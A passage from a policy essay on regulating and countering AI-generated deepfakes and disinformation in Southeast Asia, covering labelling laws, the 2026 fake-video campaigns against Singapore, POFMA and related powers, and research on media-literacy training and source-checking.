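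These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks. The Act places the duties on providers and professional users, with a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Cole incorrectly describes the duties as falling on platforms, with fines of up to 6 per cent of global revenue.

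China has gone further by regulating generators, platforms and users. The rules Leong mentions took effect in January 2023, and more detailed labelling measures followed in September 2025. Generators must add visible labels and hidden metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and label a post as AI-generated if they find it, possibly AI-generated if the uploader declares it, and suspected if they find only traces of generation. The measures also forbid people to remove the labels.

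On paper, this closes several of the gaps between generating a video and showing it in a user's feed, but Chinese platforms still miss videos. At least 40 clips spread on Douyin and WeChat with different AI narrators reading identical anti-Singapore scripts. According to PulseAugur's *AI deepfakes target Singapore in pro-China disinformation campaign*, an automated news summary, the platforms flagged only some of them.

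Chinese enforcement also has aims that have little to do with deception. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026) reports that platforms had removed nearly 29,000 AI-altered videos by the end of March in a campaign by the broadcasting regulator. The campaign targeted altered versions of classic television dramas, revolutionary history and heroic figures. Most viewers would presumably recognise a spoof of a famous drama, so the campaign seems to have been meant more to protect approved culture than to keep the public from being fooled.

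### The 2026 campaigns against Singapore

Three sets of Chinese-language or China-themed videos tested these arrangements in 2026. CNA investigated all three.

| Campaign | Platform | Videos | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Prime Minister Lawrence Wong | YouTube | Nearly 300 | Millions |
| AI-generated women presenting news | TikTok | About 500 false or misleading | More than 3 million |
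| Fake Jack Ma, founder of Alibaba | YouTube | About 260 | More than 1 million |

The Wong videos surfaced in late 2025, and seven in ten attacked the prime minister. Malay Mail (2026) reports that more than 30 channels posted the videos, which had computer-generated Mandarin voice-overs and claimed that Wong's predecessor, Lee Hsien Loong, was about to remove him. The channels filled their posts with hashtags about Singapore so that people searching for ordinary news in Chinese would find the videos. The number of real viewers is uncertain, because experts quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos* thought bots might account for some of the views.

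In a commentary for RSIS, Ang put the cost of making 20-minute videos like these at US$1 to US$2 each. Some consist of old television footage with a synthetic narrator, so they may not be deepfakes. An "AI-generated" label on such a video would be accurate about the voice but would not show viewers that the story is false.

The TikTok network was closer to Wolf News. Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026) describes at least 30 accounts that reused the same faces, voices and scripts in more than 550 videos between October 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 90 per cent of the videos were false or misleading, which accounts for the figure of about 500 in CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026). One video claimed that Singapore's foreign minister had pleaded with China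 and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that bypassed Singapore. Others blamed Malaysia's slow development on discrimination against its ethnic Chinese citizens.

The fake Jack Ma mixed praise for Singapore with falsehoods about it, according to CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026). NUS Computing's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* puts the number of videos above 300. Tung observed there that "detection does not equal rejection", meaning people keep watching videos they half suspect are synthetic. If so, a label would often confirm viewers' suspicions without making them stop watching.

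Reports of these campaigns count videos and views but not how many videos were labelled, so they don't show whether labelling helped. They do show why platforms removed some of the videos. YouTube told CNA that it had terminated the channels flagged to it under its rules on spam and deceptive practices. TikTok closed two accounts that CNA had sent it as examples, citing manipulative operations, impersonation and spam. Both companies cited deceptive conduct and acted after someone else had identified the channels or accounts. New channels soon replaced the ones YouTube had removed.

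Ang thinks platforms are worse at this in languages other than English, because their filters miss slang and cultural context. The communications scholar Lim Sun Sun, in a commentary summarised by SMU (2026), notes that systems for detecting fakes are far more expensive than those for making them, and suggests that policy may have to change the companies' business models.

In November 2026 TikTok introduced a tool that lets politicians and popular accounts find and report AI-generated videos that use their image, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). This could help with fakes of Wong or Jack Ma on TikTok, but it would do little about an invented newsreader, because the face belongs to no one who could report it. Leong observed in 2023 that invented faces defeat investigators for much the same reason.

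### Singapore's powers outside elections

ELIONA did not apply to these videos because Singapore was not holding an election. The obvious alternative was POFMA, under which a minister can order the correction or removal of a false statement of fact when the public interest requires it. A minister can also order a platform to show a correction to users in Singapore who view the material, which is useful when the person behind a channel is anonymous or abroad. Such a correction in effect labels the material as false, and labels of that kind had three times the effect of AI labels in Altay and Gilardi's experiments.

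The government chose not to use it. When Fadli Fawzi, a Workers' Party member of Parliament, asked why, MDDI (2026) answered that people in Singapore would recognise the storylines as made up and that YouTube had already removed most of the videos and accounts the ministry knew about. It acknowledged that similar ones had reappeared.

The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026) argues that the government's decision is inconsistent with the law's history. In 2019 ministers told Parliament that their main targets were large platforms, bots and foreign operations. The government has since used POFMA in 89 cases, issuing 143 ordinary correction directions and 39 directed at platforms. According to the site, most cases involved politicians, independent media and activists. The Online Citizen has received POFMA orders itself and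 is hardly neutral, but its case totals come from the POFMA Office.

I find the ministry's decision easier to defend than the pattern. Anyone in Singapore could check whether Wong was still prime minister, and a correction on a channel that YouTube is about to delete achieves little. But that reasoning works best for crude fakes and would be much weaker for a believable lie about, say, a bank, on a platform that was slow to respond.

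POFMA also has legal limits. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy notes that the law doesn't cover a deepfake that contains no factual claim, however harmful. Ang describes the content of the channels examined at RSIS as "not explicitly illegal", and a title predicting the prime minister's fall may be closer to opinion than to a false statement of fact.

Other laws cover particular harms. The Online Criminal Harms Act lets the authorities disable accounts linked to crimes such as scams. TSMP's *Tackling the Deepfake Outbreak* discusses the 2023 amendments to the Broadcasting Act, which gave the media regulator powers over platforms that carry the most harmful material, including content likely to cause racial or religious conflict. The authorities can use FICA, the foreign interference law, when they suspect a foreign principal is involved.

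The government was firmer in mid-2026, when it blocked 14 mainly Chinese-language posts claiming that Indians were overrunning Singapore. The posts were closer to shallowfakes than deepfakes because they used selected pictures of crowds in Little India and at a religious festival. Hamzah (2026), in *More fake, AI content entering S’pore’s online space*, reports that investigators traced them to a platform probably based in China but had no evidence of coordination by a government or organisation. Minister of State Goh Pei Ming justified the block by citing the posts' foreign origin and their attack on multiracialism. Officials seem to give much more weight to the harm a post might do than to whether someone used AI.

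The Online Safety Commission was due to open on 29 June 2026, giving individual victims another way to seek redress. According to Singapore Law Watch's *When a deepfake image becomes real harm*, victims must usually complain to the platform first, but can go straight to the commission over intimate images or child abuse material. The commission can order a platform to remove content or restrict an account.

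Some evidence suggests that legal duties change what platforms do. In a 2024 audit of X, researchers reported AI-generated nude images either as copyright violations, which American law requires platforms to deal with, or as non-consensual nudity. X removed the images reported as copyright violations within about a day, but removed none of the others during the three-week test. Platforms also sometimes act under their own rules. TikTok, for example, took down a post with AI-generated images of Singaporeans missing in floods in Nepal (Sun, 2026, *TikTok removes AI images of Singaporeans missing in Nepal floods*).

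### Malaysia, Vietnam and the ASEAN guides

Malaysia has concentrated on platforms. Its Online Safety Act 2025, in force since January 2026, requires large services to reduce users' exposure to harmful content and give them a way to report it. The Act's list of harms includes financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and content that stirs up hostility, but has no general category for false political claims. The TikTok videos about discrimination against Malaysian Chinese might count as stirring up hostility, but an invented story about a minister's resignation probably would not.

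Fulcrum, a commentary site run by Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, argues that Malaysian law is too slow for an election campaign because the Act works only after unlawful content has appeared. The Cybercrime Bill 2026 would create offences involving deepfakes, but prosecutors would have to prove intent, purpose and consequence, which is difficult when nobody knows who made the video.

Vietnam is closer to the European model. Its AI law, which took effect in March 2026, requires providers to add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio, images and video. Anyone who publishes such content must label it clearly if it could mislead others about real people or events. As in Europe, the law works best on identifiable companies. It is too new for anyone to know how well the authorities will enforce it.

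ASEAN has issued only voluntary guidance, which binds neither governments nor platforms. Its 2024 *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* offers general principles for organisations that design or use AI. A 2025 expansion on generative AI adds deepfakes and disinformation to the risks and encourages provenance measures such as watermarking. A shared technical standard could still help members, because a video made in one country and posted in another keeps its provenance record only if the tools and platforms in both countries support it.

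## Public literacy and cooperation across society

In the 2023 commentary reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Leong wrote that people "tend to overestimate their ability" to tell authentic images from fake ones. Leong's most direct recommendation was to train the public in information literacy, the skills of finding information, tracing its origin and checking it against other evidence. The training would emphasise visual literacy, the skill of judging images and video critically, while existing media-literacy and fact-checking programmes continued.

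"Visual literacy" could mean two quite different lessons, and Leong didn't propose a syllabus that would specify which. A teacher might show students how to look for flaws in a picture, such as a sixth finger or lips that don't match the words, or might teach them to ask who posted it, when, and why. The Lowy Institute piece, which Leong may have written, is closer to the second, since its advice to readers is to check "sources, intentions and context".

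### How well people spot fakes

Leong was right that people are overconfident about spotting deepfakes. In 2021 Nils Köbis and colleagues showed 210 people 16 short videos, half of them deepfakes. Participants judged 57.6 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and overestimated their performance. Their most common error was accepting fakes as genuine. Neither a message about the harm deepfakes do nor a cash reward for accuracy improved their scores, so campaigns that only raise awareness may not improve detection. In the Singapore Cyber Security Agency's survey, nearly 80 per cent of respondents said they were confident of spotting deepfakes, but only one in four succeeded.

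Larger studies give similar results. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) states that most people can't distinguish AI-generated text, audio and images from real content, citing two such studies. In one, Joel Frank and colleagues tested about 3,000 people in the United States, Germany and China and found that most were guessing. In the other, Alexander Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 55.5 per cent across 56 papers, which was not reliably better than chance. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that more than 12,500 players of an online quiz did somewhat better, judging 62 per cent of images correctly.

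Generators have improved since these studies, so people would probably do worse on fakes from late 2026. The tests could also overstate or understate how well people detect fakes in ordinary viewing. Participants know that some items are fake, which makes them more alert than someone scrolling through a feed, but they usually don't see the account name, caption and comments that might reveal a fake.

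### What training achieves

Short training can help people spot AI-generated faces. In 2025 Katie Gray and colleagues gave people five minutes of training on common faults in these faces, such as odd hairlines and the wrong number of teeth. People with ordinary face-recognition skills identified 31 per cent of the fake faces without training and 51 per cent with it. However, the researchers tested people straight after the training, on faces from one older type of generator. Learning to check teeth would not help with a newer model that draws them correctly.

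General advice about news depends less on the technology. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) showed Americans a short list of tips, such as investigating the source and looking for other reports. The share of false headlines that people rated as accurate fell from 32 to 24 per cent, and a smaller effect remained several weeks later. The tips also helped educated Indians surveyed online, but the benefit didn't last. The tips had no measurable effect in a rural Indian sample.

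Leong also hoped that public engagement would "inoculate" people. In psychology, inoculation means warning people about a manipulation technique before they encounter it, usually by showing them a weakened example. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran inoculation videos as advertisements on YouTube. When tested within a day, the share of viewers who could name the technique in a sample post was about five percentage points higher than among people who hadn't seen the video. The gain was small, but the advertisements were cheap and could reach millions of people. Getting better at recognising techniques may not change what people believe or share.

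The effects of inoculation fade over time. In five experiments with more than 11,000 people, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of text and video inoculation could last a month, while the effect of a game wore off sooner. Reminders helped restore the effect.

Regular teaching looks more promising than one-off campaigns. In the Indian state of Bihar, Sumitra Badrinathan gave adults a single hour of training and found no overall improvement about two weeks later. Badrinathan and other researchers then tested a classroom course lasting several months with more than 13,000 teenagers in Bihar. Four months after it ended, the students were still better at telling true from false information. The length of the course may not explain the whole difference, because teenagers in class differ from adults at home. Neither programme focused on deepfakes.

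### The cost of suspicion

Training can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling fake from genuine. Suppose someone watches 1,000 clips, 50 of them fake. Training raises the share of fakes they detect from 70 to 80 per cent, but also raises the share of genuine clips they wrongly call fake from 20 to 30 per cent.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes detected, out of 50 | 35 | 40 |
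| Genuine clips distrusted, out of 950 | 190 | 285 |

The viewer catches five more fakes but also distrusts 95 more genuine clips. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of fake and genuine clips, the same viewer would score 75 per cent both before and after the training. If the researchers reported only the share of fakes caught, the training would seem to have worked.

The numbers are invented, but researchers have found the same pattern. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) warned people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings didn't help people spot the manipulated videos, and made them more likely to call real ones fake. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed trials of inoculation games and concluded that the games mostly made players more likely to call any headline false. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks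 and media-literacy tips, among other measures, in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These reduced belief in both false and true claims.

How much this matters depends on what people watch. If 600 of the 1,000 clips were fake, the same training would help people catch 60 more fakes but also lead them to doubt 40 more genuine clips, which might be acceptable. Feeds may be moving toward that mix if Kapwing's estimate for TikTok is roughly right, although most AI-generated videos aren't made to deceive anyone. The original example is a better guide to news footage, where most clips are presumably still genuine.

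In a 2024 RSIS commentary, Leong's colleagues Ang and Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman suggested the reverse, that people may mistake real content for deepfakes because they lack digital literacy. Both could be true, since people may learn to be suspicious from a little training and learn when not to be from a better course.

### Checking the source instead

The natural reply to the objection is to teach people to check sources instead of hunting for flaws. A viewer who finds the same footage at several established outlets has reason to trust it, even if the lighting looks odd. Professional fact-checkers use "lateral reading", leaving a page almost at once to see what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and colleagues (2022) taught the method to American high-school students in six lessons, and those students improved more than others who had their usual classes.

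Leong's own later work shows where source-checking can fail. Ang and Leong tried out S.U.R.E., the checklist that Singapore's National Library Board teaches, on websites that pose as local news outlets. The letters stand for four steps:

- **Source:** find out who produced the material and whether they are trustworthy.
- **Understand:** separate facts from opinions, and ask whether the opinions come from experts.
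- **Research:** compare the material with other sources.
- **Evaluate:** look for bias.

Readers can reject a site full of conspiracy theories at once, but a site that has copied accurate stories about food and concerts for two years looks trustworthy at the first step and factual at the second. They may discover a false story only at the third step, when they look for it elsewhere. The fourth step can also mislead them, because the unbiased stories around a slanted one make it seem respectable. Ang and Leong therefore told readers not to rely on first impressions and to find out who owns a site, but warned that an anonymous owner doesn't prove bad intent.

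A site's description of itself is weak evidence that it is reliable. According to The Online Citizen, sgtimes.com, one of the six sites that Singapore blocked in April 2026, had published an article placing itself among the country's mainstream media. In five experiments published in 2024, Kevin Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched online to check a false article became more likely to believe it, especially when the search returned low-quality results. A network of fake news sites could exploit this by publishing the same story several times. Source-checking is still the better lesson, but students need to learn which sources count as independent.

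It also doesn't guarantee that people will act on what they find. Anthony Tung remarked of the fake Jack Ma videos that detecting a fake isn't the same as rejecting it, and experimental evidence supports him. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing and warned them that it was fake. Many participants who believed the warning still let the video influence their judgement of the person's guilt. Those viewers would pass a literacy test in which they only had to say whether the video was real.

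### Singapore's programmes

Singapore was emphasising education before deepfakes became common. A parliamentary committee reported on deliberate online falsehoods in September 2018, and *Singapore teaches Asia how to fight fake news* (2018), an opinion piece in The Jakarta Post, praised it for treating education as the first and longest-term solution. The National Library Board promotes its S.U.R.E. programme in schools, workplaces and the community. Pek and Wang write in *National Library Board's Public Education on Information Literacy* that the programme aims to encourage Singaporeans to think critically about information. The Infocomm Media Development Authority also runs Digital Skills for Life, which started in 2024 and teaches beginners, many of them elderly, to do everyday tasks online and stay safe.

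Ang and Leong wanted to add a short public explainer on common manipulation tactics, such as mixing harmless lifestyle stories with propaganda. This is closer to what psychologists call inoculation than anything in Leong's 2023 commentary. They also suggested exposing suspect sites to public scrutiny. In 2025 Leong and Ang called for "discernment and healthy scepticism", but didn't explain how readers could tell healthy scepticism from unhealthy scepticism.

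The AI-generated videos about Prime Minister Lawrence Wong brought the subject back to Parliament. MDDI had responded by pointing to its public education resources and urging people to rely on official sources. In *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On AI and Media Literacy*, delivered on 2 March, Workers' Party member Fadli Fawzi (2026) welcomed this response but doubted that it was enough. Fadli asked for structured, long-term programmes, especially for vulnerable groups such as seniors, and for workshops and school lessons in practical steps such as finding the original footage. The evidence from Bihar supports the request for sustained teaching, but it comes from teenagers and is of little help in deciding how to reach seniors.

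A week earlier another member, Henry Kwek, had asked the government to fund public service media "adequately and sustainably", as reported in Marketing-Interactive's *'Adequate' public media funding urged as AI disinformation rises* (2026). His request complements the one for literacy training, because telling people to check a clip against reliable news is useful only if they have such news in a language they read. The videos about Wong were in Chinese, and Ang argued in a March 2026 RSIS commentary for multilingual monitoring and a larger role for trusted community representatives.

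Chew Han Ei of Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies offered a reason to start literacy training with the least skilled. *DRUMS 2025* (2026), RSIS's report on the 2025 CENS conference, summarises Chew's finding that trust in digital services rises quickly as people acquire basic literacy but may fall again among professionals such as IT workers, who are more sceptical. An IT worker's doubts may be well founded, since trust is not the same as accuracy, but a beginners' course seems less likely to produce the blanket suspicion that critics of training fear.

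### Dividing the work

Literacy is one part of what officials and researchers call whole-of-society resilience. The idea is that no single institution can stop disinformation, so each should do what it is best placed to do.

A cloned voice of a bank's chief executive, announcing that withdrawals will stop tomorrow, might spread through family WhatsApp groups. Schools and libraries should already have taught people to check before forwarding. A recipient could look for the story on a news site or send the clip to CheckMate, a community-led Singapore service on WhatsApp and Telegram that combines volunteers with professional fact-checkers. Journalists would call the bank and publish its answer. The government would confirm that the bank is open and, if necessary, order a correction. The platform would remove public copies and limit forwarding, but it can't read encrypted messages, so much depends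 on whether someone in the family group objects.

That last step is difficult. At the 2025 conference, the anthropologist Sahana Udupa explained that people in trusted chat groups may feel obliged to affirm a message, especially one from a senior relative. Clint Watts, who leads Microsoft's threat analysis centre, added that people are more likely to believe a deepfake when they see it in private, with nobody to check it with. A course on how to correct relatives politely may be as useful as one on spotting deepfakes by their lighting and shadows.

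Udupa, Watts and Ong Keng Yong, a senior RSIS official, were giving their own views, not Leong's. Ong called for a "whole-of-society effort" at the 2024 conference, according to *Disinformation, Rumours, Untruths, Misinformation and Smears (DRUMS) Conference 2024* (Tan, Prada and colleagues, 2025). Others at RSIS had made a similar appeal in its *Fake News* in 2018.

Leong's own contributions came earlier and deal with fake news and foreign interference rather than deepfakes. Haciyakupoglu, Hui and colleagues (2018), in *Countering Fake News*, a report Leong co-wrote, recommended combining law with other measures: preparation before events such as elections, fact-checking and crisis communication during them, and media literacy over the long term. In March 2020 Leong alone wrote RSIS's *Securing Elections and Beyond*, which drew lessons from Canada's 2019 election. It recommended that Singapore:

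- consider measures Canada had taken, including heavier regulation of social media platforms;
- adopt a protocol for serious incidents during an election;
- set up a task force on election threats;
- give the major political parties cybersecurity help;
- raise citizens' awareness, with support for digital literacy campaigns.

This programme is broader than the one in Leong's deepfake commentary and calls for much more regulation of platforms. A month later, in RSIS's *Countermeasures Against Foreign Interference*, Leong and five colleagues again proposed a task force and warned governments not to mistake a foreign body's legitimate activity for interference.

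A task force addresses a weakness of whole-of-society plans, in which everyone can assume somebody else is dealing with the problem. Lithuania has gone further. Darius Buta, an adviser at its National Crisis Management Centre, told the 2025 conference that officials rate information attacks on a ten-point scale. They may ignore an incident that scores two or three, because a response could bring it more attention. Singapore's decision not to issue POFMA orders over the Wong videos could be defended on similar grounds.

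### Indonesia and the Philippines

Digital literacy programmes still have many people to reach in Indonesia, where 96.7 per cent of respondents to a national survey had never attended one, Pieter Pandie of the Centre for Strategic and International Studies in Jakarta told the 2024 conference. Many checked information with only a quick Google search. Fact-checkers have had to make up for this lack of training, and many newsrooms have worked together since 2018 through a project called CekFakta. Indra (2024), in *AI-fueled disinformation in Southeast Asia shows need for fact-checking, literacy*, describes a realistic video of President Joko Widodo speaking fluent Mandarin that went viral in late 2023 before fact-checkers exposed it as an AI edit.

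Training can work when it suits the audience. In 2024 Matthew Facciani and colleagues tested Gali Fakta, a game set in an Indonesian messaging app, and found that players became better at recognising false headlines and less willing to share them. They measured these effects soon after play, so the benefit may not have lasted.

The Philippines made media and information literacy a senior high school subject in 2016. It also has well-established fact-checkers, including Vera Files, which works with Meta's fact-checking programme. According to Angie Drobnic Holan of the International Fact-Checking Network, Vera Files has found that AI is "supercharging" scams. Meta has ended the programme in the United States but continues it elsewhere, so part of the Philippine effort depends on a foreign company's decision.

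Teaching media literacy doesn't change the motives of people who knowingly spread disinformation in Indonesia and the Philippines. In *Tackling the Disinformation Ecosystem*, Janjira Sombatpoonsiri of Chulalongkorn University reports on interviews with Indonesian "buzzers", or paid influence workers, who had spread rumours about Rohingya refugees before the 2024 election. Some were homemakers and single mothers who needed the money but also felt a moral duty to defend their homeland. In the Philippines, devoted fans of former president Rodrigo Duterte defended him without needing to be paid. Janjira recommends cutting off the income from such campaigns and having election monitors watch political advertising.

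### Cooperation through ASEAN

ASEAN's information ministers discussed fake news at a meeting in Singapore in 2018. GMA News' *Strategies to fight fake news proposed; PHL's 2016 AMRI campaign lauded* reports that Heng Swee Keat, then Singapore's finance minister, proposed four strategies, of which the first was education and awareness and the second was detection. The ministers adopted a joint declaration that year, and ASEAN followed it in 2023 with guidelines on how governments should handle false information. The guidelines are voluntary, like ASEAN's AI guides.

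Ang and Faizal proposed that defence ministries share information about AI-powered influence operations through ASEAN's cybersecurity centre in Singapore, which already runs a platform for sharing details of malware. They acknowledged that ministries guard such intelligence closely. Pandie noted that Southeast Asian governments often hesitate to disclose foreign interference at all. Fact-checkers in neighbouring countries can't warn the public about campaigns that these governments keep secret.

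Jacobo Quintanilla of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, told the 2025 conference that ASEAN still has no norm explicitly prohibiting cross-border disinformation campaigns. The centre has helped political parties in Thailand and Indonesia agree on voluntary codes of conduct for social media, and Quintanilla thought ASEAN could lead in developing regional rules. Participants suggested starting with harms that every government condemns, and pointed to six Southeast Asian countries that already cooperate against child sexual abuse material.

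Political disinformation will be harder to agree on, partly because governments and parties in the region have used it themselves. Benjamin Loh of Monash University Malaysia told the same conference that before 2018 many of Malaysia's "cyber troopers", who promoted parties and attacked their opponents online, were salaried government employees. A ban on cross-border campaigns would not cover domestic operations like these.
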